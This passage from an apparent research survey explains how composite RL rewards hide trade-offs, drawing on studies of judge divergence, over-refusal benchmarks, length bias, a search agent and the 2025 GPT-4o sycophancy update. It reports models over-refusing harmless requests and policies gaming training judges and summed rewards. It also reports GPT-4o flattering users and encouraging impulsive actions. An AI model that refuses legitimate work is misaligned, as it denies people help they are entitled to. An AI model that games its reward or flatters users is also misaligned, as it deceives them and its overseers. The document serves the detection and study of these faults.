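Halving the length limit shortened the answers by 42% but barely helped, so length alone probably isn't the cause. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, however, so this test doesn't fully rule it out. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, while removing or penalising some undesirable ones, didn't help either. Reweighting also failed to prevent a collapse in the earlier experiments.

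The KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, restored most of the appropriateness at its highest setting, but mainly by preventing the model from changing. Coverage ended less than two points above the untrained model's, and the answers were nearly as short as that model's.

Changing how the criteria combine recovered less appropriateness than the strongest penalty did, but the policy kept learning, and its coverage ended slightly higher than with the weighted sum. Grouping helps because the policy gets little reward for meeting isolated easy criteria and a lot for completing a group. If a group has three criteria, each with weight w, and the policy goes from never meeting one of them to always meeting it, a weighted sum increases the reward by w. If the group instead gives a reward of 3w only when all three are met, and the other two are each met independently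 10% of the time, the same improvement increases the expected reward by 3w × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03w. If the other two are each met 90% of the time, the increase is 2.43w.

### Aggregation or missing criteria?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to what rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to how rubrics add up the scores for the criteria they include. That paper's controls support both explanations.

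Training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered an average of 8.9 of those points, about a third, though the gain ranged from 3.5 to 14.5 points between runs. This is the cleanest evidence for the effect of aggregation, because nothing else changed. The single overall score recovered slightly more, but a judge giving such a score can also consider qualities that aren't on the list.

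Keeping the sum and adding one criterion recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping. The added criterion is that the response should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This is close to what the physicians' criteria check, so the gain partly reflects training for the test. Even so, the gain supports the view that the original rubrics left out something important.

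The two changes also work together. Adding the criterion to the single overall score raised appropriateness from 36.7 to 44.1. Adding it to the paper's own grouped rubrics, which also reword each group and state what would make an answer fail it, raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. These gains of 7.4 and 6.3 points are close to the 8.2 points the criterion added on its own, which suggests that aggregation and missing criteria are largely separate faults. About 10 points of the loss remain after fixing both. The group scores are still summed, so a policy can still trade one group for another, and neither fix makes the rubric complete.

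In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. Science rubrics include requirements such as a specific derivation, which a policy can't meet just by mentioning the derivation, so grouping had less credit for mere mentions to remove.

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) studied both faults in general chat. They sorted each rubric's criteria into five qualities, such as factual reliability and communication style, and plotted the score for each quality during training. The total score rose while the score for communication style stayed flat. When they plotted the conciseness criteria separately, that score fell steadily. Here the rubric did include conciseness, but other criteria outweighed it.

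They also report that communication style declined after they removed the part of its score that the other qualities predict. This is weaker evidence than the direct decline in conciseness. If the other qualities improve and usually rise together with style, the remainder will fall even when style hasn't changed.

To test whether imbalance was a cause, Xia and colleagues standardized each quality within its group of responses and weighted the qualities equally. Late in training, the average score on a chat benchmark was 72.5, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary sum. Averaging the qualities without standardizing them gave 64.8, probably because the qualities with the widest spread dominated, as the theory of effective weights predicts. To test whether missing criteria were a cause, they used a reward model trained on general human preferences. Training with that model alone gave 77.1, and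 combining it with the rubric and removing the overlap gave 79.6. In chat, then, information from outside the rubric helped more than rebalancing the rubric. But the benchmark also measures overall preference, which gives a preference model an advantage.

Scoring each criterion separately will reveal the trade if the rubric contains a criterion for the quality that fell, as with conciseness in chat. Without such a criterion, every score can rise while the quality gets worse, and only a held-out axis will show the loss.

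### When two judges' curves diverge

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used two judges to follow training runs of up to 8 billion parameters. Every 20 steps, a cheap training judge and a stronger reference judge, which cost about 20 times as much, graded the same responses to prompts from outside the training data. The researchers tracked four quantities:

- the reference judge's score, as the best available estimate of quality
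- the gap between the two judges' scores
- the overclaim fraction, which is the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and the reference judge rejects
- the full rubric reward on the training prompts, to check that a remedy hasn't simply slowed learning

Unlike the exploitation rate, the overclaim fraction covers every criterion, including those the policy appeared to satisfy from the start. It is also more informative than the gap, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge accepted 87.7% of criteria and the reference judge 48.7%, a gap of 39.0 points. The overclaim fraction was 41.5%, and the reverse error, where only the reference judge accepts a criterion, was 2.5%, so nearly all the disagreement was excess credit from the training judge.

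The proposed remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy can't depend on any one of them. The table compares its science results with those of ordinary training, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| | All criteria | About half dropped at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Reference judge's score | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Gap between the judges | 37.2 | 29.5 |
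| Overclaim fraction | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Reward on training prompts | 94.8 | 95.7 |

The two runs have nearly identical training rewards, but the reference judge's scores for them differ by seven points. With only one run of each kind, chance may explain some of the difference.

In the ordinary medical run, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this divergence. A fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises.

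The argument is sound if the bias is the same for every response. A similar one works for a judge that makes yes-or-no mistakes at fixed rates. If a judge accepts 90% of the criteria that a response meets and 40% of those it doesn't, then

judged pass rate = 0.40 + (0.90 − 0.40) × true pass rate

With this judge, a fall in the true rate from 50% to 40% appears as a fall from 65% to 60%. The measured rate still falls, but by less, so the gap between this judge and a perfect one grows from 15 to 20 points. The gap can therefore widen even if neither judge's error rates change, which makes curves moving in opposite directions stronger evidence than a widening gap.

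But the argument fails if a judge's bias depends on a style that the policy is learning. Suppose the true quality of the responses stays at 50 throughout training, while the share that open with a bulleted summary rises from 10% to 90%. The training judge adds 20 points to responses that open with a summary, and the reference judge subtracts 10.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
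| True quality | 50 | 50 |
| Responses with a bulleted summary | 10% | 90% |
| Training judge's score | 52 | 68 |
| Reference judge's score | 49 | 41 |

The curves diverge even though response quality and both judges' standards stay the same. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes a judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias. By that definition, the policy in the example has gamed the training judge, but it would be wrong to conclude from the fall in the reference score that its responses got worse.

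Judges' errors do change in practice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge from the training judge's family accepted 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria while DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected them, when both graded the untrained model's answers. After training with the weighted sum, that share rose to between 44% and 46%. The disagreement alone doesn't show which judge became less accurate.

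Tests with an independent record of success can show whether a judge's errors depend on which agent it is judging. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had AI judges assess code fixes from 35 versions of a coding agent, after software tests had established which fixes worked. All three judges in the main analysis made errors that depended on the agent, even after accounting for the task and whether the fix worked. They accepted a larger share of the failed fixes from more capable agents. In a customer-service test, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official reward ignored. The study compared different agents rather than checkpoints from one training run, but reinforcement learning also changes a model's habits and abilities, so similar errors could arise between checkpoints.

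Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their curves alone can't rule out that the reference judge's errors change with the policy. Their best supporting evidence is the responses from late in ordinary training, which had faults anyone can see without relying on a judge. They consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response hit the length limit.

Where the faults are less obvious, people need to grade a sample of responses from both checkpoints, preferably to the same prompts. Correcting the later checkpoint's score using a judge's accuracy on only the earlier one can make the comparison less accurate. When Li tried this with successive coding agents, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Judges also saved little human effort in these paired comparisons, since adding their verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the confidence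 interval by only 5%.

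## Counting refusals and measuring length

Developers can also count how often a model refuses and how much it writes at every checkpoint. Neither count needs a reward model, and both take less time than setting up judges or raters and finding their errors. The counts are informative because refusing and changing length are among the easiest ways for a model to gain on one reward component while losing on another. A refusal is almost always harmless, a long answer satisfies more items on a checklist, and a bare guess satisfies any brevity reward. A sudden change in either count is a good reason to read the responses, but it doesn't prove that anything got worse.

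### Harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes

A single refusal rate can't distinguish a safer model from one that refuses more harmless requests. Developers therefore measure refusals on two sets of prompts. One contains harmful requests, which the model should refuse. The other contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and refusing these is called over-refusal.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten kinds, including words with two meanings, violence in video games and questions about history. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts, made by changing as few words as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". The models tested included Meta's Llama 2, whose developers had tracked false refusals themselves (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused, as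 judged by hand. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation.

| Model | Safe prompts, full refusal | Safe prompts, partial refusal | Unsafe prompts, full or partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 without it | 14.0% | 15.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 96.5% |
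| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 99.5% |

Llama 2 refused 29.6% of safe prompts without its system prompt and 59.6% with it. Testing only unsafe prompts would not have revealed this increase, because the model refused all of them with or without the system prompt.

The same thing can happen during training. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of short refusals. Increasing the number of examples from 256 to 2,048 only reduced compliance with one set of harmful prompts from 3% to 1%, but it reduced compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 48% to 16%. When the examples gave only the reasons for refusing, compliance with the safe prompts stayed at 70% or above. This training was supervised and used no reward, but a harmlessness reward could have the same effect.

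Refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of look-alike prompts. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.5% of the prompts in one over-refusal test and 48.1% in another. The ranking of models can also change from test to test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly less than Llama-3.3-70B on XSTest (13.2% and 15.6%) but far more on PHTest (25.6% and 5.8%). Some tests cover a single subject. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) uses borderline questions about computer security, and found that one coding model refused 70% of them while several others refused fewer than 15%.

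An over-refusal rate means little without the name of the test. Developers should use the same prompts at every checkpoint so that they can list each prompt that switched from an answer to a refusal. The list is usually short enough to read in full, and reading it is a better way to learn what changed than looking at the rate.

### What counts as a refusal

Röttger and colleagues sorted responses into three classes. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, however inaccurate. Full refusal includes responses that only suggest an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. Partial refusal mixes the two, as when a model objects to "killing time" at an airport and then suggests ways to pass the time.

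In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) use a finer scale for biology research questions. They asked 19 models to help with each of 141 protein-design tasks five times, and AI judges classified the responses.

| Class | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | 52.8% |
| Partial compliance, with parts left out and caveats added | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal, which deflects or answers a different question | 1.1% |
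| Direct refusal | 29.1% |
| Nothing usable, for other reasons | 1.3% |

The refusal rate for these responses is 29% if only direct refusals count and 47% if everything short of full compliance counts. A model that learns to hedge instead of refusing would lower the first rate but might not change the second. Plotting every class separately is safest.

The classifier that is cheapest to run searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" at the start of a response. It wrongly counted a refusal when GPT-4 expressed sympathy to a user with a dead hamster before explaining how to dispose of it. Its errors also depend on how a model words its refusals, which is a more serious problem when comparing checkpoints. Röttger and colleagues labelled responses by hand and found that removing Llama 2's system prompt cut refusals of safe prompts by 30 percentage points. The phrase search measured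 a drop of only 22 points, and GPT-4, used as a classifier, measured 20. Reinforcement learning can change wording too, so a model that learns to decline without apologising may appear to refuse less. Developers can guard against this by labelling a small sample by hand at both the first and last checkpoints.

### A loss that the average hides

An average score can also hide over-refusal, because borderline prompts are usually a minority. Suppose 80% of the prompts in a helpfulness test are ordinary and 20% are borderline but harmless.

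| Prompts | Share of test | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Borderline | 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| All | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |

The gain contributes 0.8 × 0.05 = +0.04 to the average and the loss contributes 0.2 × −0.20 = −0.04, so the helpfulness curve is flat. If harmlessness rose at the same time, a developer tracking the two components separately would conclude that the model had become safer without becoming less helpful.

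Refusals alone could explain this loss. If a refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and an answer to a borderline prompt averages 0.67, raising the refusal rate on those prompts from 10% to 40% lowers their average score from 0.60 to 0.40. Across the whole test, refusals would rise only from 2% to 8%. If 5% of the test prompts were borderline, average helpfulness across the test would rise by 0.0375, and the model would seem to have improved on both components.

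Developers need to split a reward into components and then split each component by type of prompt. They should choose the types before the run because, with enough types, the score on at least one will get worse by chance.

### A perfect safety score

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model with a reward model that had learned partly from human safety ratings. The trained model had a perfect safety score because it refused every request in the test, including the harmless ones.

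The problem came from the ratings. For harmless prompts, only a third of the data included a refusal ranked as a bad response, so the reward model had little evidence that refusing a safe request was wrong. It scored such refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of its training data, but they were enough to badly damage the policy. The researchers added more examples of bad refusals and trained again.

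They compared the corrected model with one trained only for helpfulness and one trained with a new method, rule-based rewards. This method uses an AI grader to check simple statements about a response, such as that it refuses or lectures the user, and adds a weighted sum of the results to the helpfulness reward.

| Training | Responses free of disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score |
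|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 87.0% | 97.8% | 92.1 |
| With human safety ratings | 99.0% | 84.4% | 91.1 |
| With rule-based rewards | 94.0% | 95.0% | 94.4 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, 2ab / (a + b). It is nearly the same for the first two models, although one produces disallowed content 13% of the time and the other refuses 16% of harmless requests. F1 can hide a trade as a composite reward can, because it is also a composite. On XSTest, the model trained on human ratings refused only 4.5% of safe prompts, so that test alone would have made over-refusal look like a small problem.

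Refusals can also improve a score that doesn't measure safety. *HalluLens* (2025) measures how often models make up answers to factual questions. Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, 26.8%, but it wrongly declined 56.8% of the questions. GPT-4o was wrong on 45.2% of its attempts and declined 4.1%. Over all questions, Llama therefore answered about 32% correctly and GPT-4o about 53%.

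| Model | Declined | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 43% | 53% |

Which is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, Llama scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about 0.66 points. A developer who plotted only the error rate among attempted questions would not see that the choice depends on this penalty.

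### System cards and outside tests in 2026

Developers now publish some of these measurements in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's 2026 cards discuss harmful requests and over-refusal side by side, and results on the two often change differently between models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in a test of cyber-related coding tasks, but also over-refuses more. The results in the Claude Opus 5 card are better on both measures. Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also says the model's answers are longer and more detailed than is desirable in some conversations about reducing harm, a problem that neither refusal rate measures.

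Weidener and colleagues independently compared OpenAI and Google models available in May 2026. Besides their main test, they wrote 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse and sent each one five times.

| Model | Refusals of clearly harmful requests |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 45.3% |
| All four Claude models | 100% |

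The smaller models from OpenAI and Google refused far less often than the larger ones, so a result for a company's main model may not apply to its smaller ones.

On the main test, refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, even though every task had a legitimate research purpose. Each group of three similarly worded tasks included one about an ordinary human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one about a protein from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. Youden's J, a measure of how well refusals track risk, is a model's refusal rate on the most dangerous proteins minus its rate on the ordinary ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting the most dangerous tier.

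J rests on the assumption that refusing the most dangerous tier is correct, which is debatable when the request describes legitimate research. J is also the difference between two rates, and a fall in J doesn't show which rate moved, so both should appear next to it.

A refusal may also come from a filter around the trained model rather than from the model itself, as Anthropic's refusals on the 15 harmful requests did. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 says that its separate classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes how the classifiers affected outside tests of Fable 5. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In a test of long tasks, the model refused about 35% and handed the work to Claude Opus 4.8. The switch was recorded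 in a separate log and not in the response, so a phrase search would have missed it.

Anthropic's own card for Fable 5 reports very low over-refusal, but that doesn't contradict this result because the card's finding covers its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Anyone comparing the numbers needs to know which subjects they cover and whether the filters were on. Developers should count the model's own refusals with the filters off to diagnose a training run, and count refusals with the filters on to find out what users experience.

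### Damage to harmless requests in a multimodal study

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer or refuse questions about images. Their simplest reward depended mostly on whether the response contained a refusal.

| Type of request | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
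| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Refusing scores 6 points more than answering on a risky request and 3 points less on a benign one. A model that can't tell them apart therefore scores higher by always refusing than by always answering if more than a third of the requests are risky. In the training set without ambiguous requests, 234 of 649 were risky, or 36%. A small penalty for each word favors refusing even more, since refusals are short. The designers intended this asymmetry, but a developer could easily create a similar one by accident, and could detect it before training with the same arithmetic.

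After the models were trained, an AI judge labelled 42.6% of the smallest model's responses and 18.3% of the largest model's as reward hacking, a category that includes needless refusals and generic answers. Training with a second reward, which also gave credit for using words from a reference answer, lowered these rates to 25.5% and 11.9%.

The study's "benign worse rate" of 86.1% is the share of benign requests for which a judge, scoring from 0 to 10, gave the model's response a lower score after reinforcement learning than before. It is not the share of benign requests that the model refused. Because the training used a deliberately extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and took away a point for most other responses, the figure is evidence of how much damage a bad reward can do, but not of how common such damage is.

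A less extreme result may be more useful to developers. With the second reward, the largest model's average score rose by 0.22 points, yet 26.4% of its responses scored lower than before. Some of that is probably noise, because two responses sampled from an unchanged model would also get different scores. Comparing two sets of responses from the original model would show how much. The study also counts "template refusals", which contain a refusal phrase and have at most 20 tokens. This count combines refusals and length, and it would detect a model that keeps giving one stock refusal.

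### Comparing quality at equal length

Length needs a different comparison, because there is no set of prompts on which every extra word is wrong. It should test whether a model's responses have improved after accounting for their length.

Suppose that 100-token answers earn a reward of 0.2 and 200-token answers earn 0.8, before and after training. If the model switches from mostly short answers to mostly long ones, its average reward rises a lot, although answers of any given length earn no more than before. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested for this in three training runs. They grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges, measured the gain in reward within each group, and averaged the gains, weighting each by the size of its group.

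| Training data | Average length before and after | Total gain in reward | Gain at equal length | Share of gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 tokens | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 tokens | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 → 94 tokens | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

Almost none of the WebGPT gain remained at equal length. However, few responses from before and after training had similar lengths, so this estimate relies on a small part of the data. When the researchers repeated the run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths stayed closer together and 15% of the gain remained. Developers should report how many responses they could match, because a length-matched comparison needs enough overlap to be meaningful.

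Singhal and colleagues also trained models on a reward that depended only on length. AI judges preferred these models to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, about as often as they preferred models trained with the learned reward (58% and 63%). A preference for long answers doesn't explain the WebGPT result well. The length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Training for length seems to have changed something else that the judges liked, perhaps the amount of description.

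In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) recommend plotting each checkpoint's quality, as scored by a judge, against its average response length. The best scores at each length form a frontier. A training method is better if its frontier is higher, but a method that only moves along the same frontier has raised its score by making responses longer.

They used the plot to test a reward model with two outputs, one trained to follow length and the other trained to be unrelated to it. They discarded the length output during reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, and the reward model still predicted human choices almost as well (69.2% compared with 70.1%). Eight students compared responses from models whose responses had similar average lengths, and preferred those from the models trained with the new reward.

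But a reward model can still favour longer responses when the correlation between its reward and length is near zero. When people had preferred the shorter of two responses, the original reward model matched their choice 39.3% of the time and *ODIN*'s matched it 45.4% of the time, so *ODIN*'s still scored the longer response higher in more than half of these pairs. Measuring accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one is an easy way to detect this bias, which the overall correlation can miss.

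A third approach is to adjust the win rate statistically, as the benchmark AlpacaEval does. A simple version fits a curve to the judge's verdicts:

probability of winning = σ(a + b × difference in length)

Here a measures the new model's advantage at equal length and b measures the effect of extra length. Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.5 per hundred words, and the new model always writes 200 words more than the old one. Its raw win rate is σ(1.1) = 75%. Its length-adjusted win rate, with the length difference set to zero, is σ(0.1) = 52%. With real data, the length difference must vary from prompt to prompt, or the fit can't separate a from b.

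All three methods can overcorrect. If a model has learned to add a useful warning or a missing step, the extra words are part of the improvement, and adjusting for length removes credit for them. A large gap between raw and adjusted win rates means the gain came with extra length. Someone has to read the extra text, or ask raters whether it helped, to know whether it was padding.

### Padding and truncated reasoning

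Developers once worried mainly about reward models that favoured long answers, but recent models can wrongly favour either long or short ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a wordier version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often in both the short and wordy versions.

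The oldest reward model did no better than chance on answers of normal length but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. However, an AI model wrote the padded versions, so they may also have been worse in other ways.

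Across a broad set of responses, the reward from one of the newer models rose with length (a correlation of 0.27), even though that model belonged to the group that tended to penalise wordiness when the content was the same. The longer responses in that set may just be better on average, so the correlation alone doesn't show how the model treats length. To measure that, developers need to vary the length of a response while keeping its content fixed.

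Fein and colleagues used these reward models to select the best of 64 answers to each math problem, but didn't train policies with them. Removing the length signal raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Reinforcement learning can exploit a small bias more thoroughly than one round of selection does, so this small gain is weak evidence that the length bias would do little harm in training.

For models that reason before answering, a fall in length can be more worrying than a rise. The nine-token answers in the earlier math runs are the clearest example, and measuring length alone would have revealed them. An average can hide a milder version of the problem. If half of a model's responses shrink from 200 tokens to 20 and the other half grow from 200 to 380, the average stays at 200. Developers should therefore plot the median length, the lengths of the shortest and longest tenths of responses,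 and the share of responses that reach the length limit.

It also helps to measure the length of the reasoning separately from that of the final answer, and to group problems by difficulty. A brevity reward is meant to shorten reasoning on easy problems without reducing accuracy. If reasoning also gets shorter on hard problems and accuracy on them falls, the model is probably trading correctness for brevity.

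### When the counts mislead

A model that used to help with harmful requests should refuse more after safety training, but on a test that mixes harmful and harmless prompts, this improvement would look like a loss. Testing the two kinds of prompt separately solves the problem only if they are labelled correctly. In Mu and colleagues' training data, human labels matched the automatic ones for only 85% of the prompts automatically labelled harmless. A few points of apparent over-refusal could therefore be correct refusals of mislabelled prompts.

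The refusal count can also stay low while the answers get worse. Half of the 18 leading models that Weidener and colleagues tested often hedged on the most dangerous tier but helped anyway, and a yes-or-no count would include these answers as ordinary compliance. The same Anthropic card that reports very low over-refusal for Fable 5 describes some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Refusal counts miss useless answers as well as harmful ones. Under XSTest's rules, a model that replaced its refusals with vague or wrong answers would have a perfect record on safe prompts. So when refusals fall, developers need to rate the new answers for safety and usefulness.

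Length has a similar weakness. At least some of the gain on technical questions in Singhal and colleagues' experiments suggests that longer answers may be better. The clinical experiment with a halved length limit suggested that a quality can also fall for reasons that have little to do with length.

Both counts become much less informative once developers train on them. A model penalized for refusing safe prompts may learn to answer the kinds of prompt in the training set and still refuse others. A model trained toward a fixed length can replace caveats with content that earns more reward without changing its word count. Fein and colleagues point out that correcting one bias in a reward model may redirect it into another, because features such as length, style and confidence tend to occur together. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest over-refusal rate also makes that rate less informative,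 though to a lesser degree, even if the rate was never part of the reward.

Developers can keep one set of prompts and one classifier out of both training and checkpoint selection. Mu and colleagues' main evaluation reused parts of the training reward, so they also scored responses to unsafe requests from real users with two other classifiers. Rule-based rewards made the model safer than helpfulness training alone by all three measures, but the size of the improvement varied. The share of safe responses rose by 27 percentage points when measured with the classifier related to the reward, 22 with OpenAI's moderation model, and 10 with Meta's Llama Guard 2.

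## Reports from real training runs and released models

Most of the experiments described so far were designed to study reward trades. Developers have also published a few accounts of trades they ran into while building a system they wanted to use. These accounts have weaker controls than the experiments, but they record which metric looked good at the time, which separate measure revealed the loss, and how long the loss took to detect.

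### A search agent with five summed rewards

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. When the reward measured only correctness, the model got better at guessing but not at searching, so Verma added four more reward components.

| Component | Effect on the reward | What it measures |
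|---|---|---|
| Correctness (F1) | Adds 0 to 1 | Words shared by the answer and the known answer |
| Grounding | Adds | Words shared by the answer and the retrieved passages |
| Cost | Subtracts | Number of searches and turns |
| Redundancy | Subtracts | Similarity between search queries |
| Invalid actions | Subtracts | Malformed search requests |

The reward was a weighted sum, so the agent could earn credit for grounding and avoid the three penalties whether or not its answer was right.

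At step 500, the training score was rising, and exact match (the share of held-out questions on which the agent gave exactly the known answer) averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000, exact match had fallen by about a quarter, to about 19.9%, even though the training score had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88%.

The measurements show reward and accuracy splitting between steps 500 and 1,000, although Verma dates the split to step 1,302, when the run collapsed. Stopping when exact match fell would have ended the run at least 300 steps before the collapse.

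The account is unclear about what the agent was doing by then. According to the text, it learned to search a lot, but the results table lists about one query per question at step 1,000. The table fits the reward better, because the reward penalized every search and a single query can't repeat an earlier one. An agent that searched once and copied a phrase from the results would score well on grounding, cost and redundancy even if the phrase was wrong. Reading a few dozen transcripts would show which description is right. Verma also built a log that records each question's queries, whether the retrieved text supported the answer, and what went wrong in incorrect answers.

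The loss may not have shown up in the correctness component either. Verma doesn't report F1 separately at these two steps, and F1 is more forgiving than exact match. In an example log entry, an answer that names the right city but continues as a full sentence gets an F1 of 0.31 and fails exact match. If the agent's answers became wordier, exact match would have fallen further than F1. Without the component scores and their weights, readers can't use the accounting identity to work out where the 0.50 came from.

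When the run collapsed at step 1,302, responses had grown until they hit the length limit. Cut-off answers were a likely cause, so Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. This rules out the original limit as the root cause of the collapse. It provides less evidence about what caused the earlier fall in exact match, which appears in the table before any problem with length.

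Verma concluded that the problem came from adding the components together, and tested this by changing how they combined. The new reward multiplied the four search components by F1 × σ(F1), which is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one. According to Verma, the agent then stopped gaining reward by getting worse, which supports that conclusion.

But two other comparison runs show that the plain sum doesn't always lead to a collapse, and that a collapse can happen without any auxiliary component. One run used the plain sum and did worse than the new reward, but didn't collapse. The other used F1, the primary reward, alone and collapsed into excessive searching before Verma stopped it at around step 600. Because this primary-only run ended so early, it can't show how accurate the agent would have been at step 1,000 without the added components.

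The size of the loss is uncertain too. Verma at first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions from each benchmark, and later found that two headline scores were 7 and 11 points lower when measured on 500 questions each. If the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% was measured on 36 questions from each of six benchmarks, it would be about 1.7 standard errors, treating the two checkpoints' errors as independent. With 500 questions per benchmark, it would be more than six standard errors.

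Even two of the larger tests, each with 500 questions per benchmark, gave the same model different averages, about 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't resolved the difference, but suspects some mismatch in the questions, tool description, answer matching, checkpoint or search index. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall that revealed the problem, so the fall is meaningful only if the two checkpoints were tested in exactly the same way.

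This is one practitioner's account, and it is probably most useful because it includes details that complicate the simple story of reward rising while accuracy falls.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

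OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

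Adding a new reward signal can weaken the influence of an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. If a reward has two uncorrelated components with equal effective weights, each has a correlation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the total. Adding a third component of the same kind lowers this to 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. These numbers only illustrate the effect, because OpenAI hasn't published its weights or the spread of its signals.

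Before the launch, results were generally positive in both offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model.

However, the A/B tests weren't independent of the new reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the tests' metrics, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users rate agreeable answers highly, a model trained on those ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them. This is similar to evaluating a policy with the judge used to train it, except that the judges here were people. A good A/B result was evidence that users liked the model, but only weak evidence about anything else.

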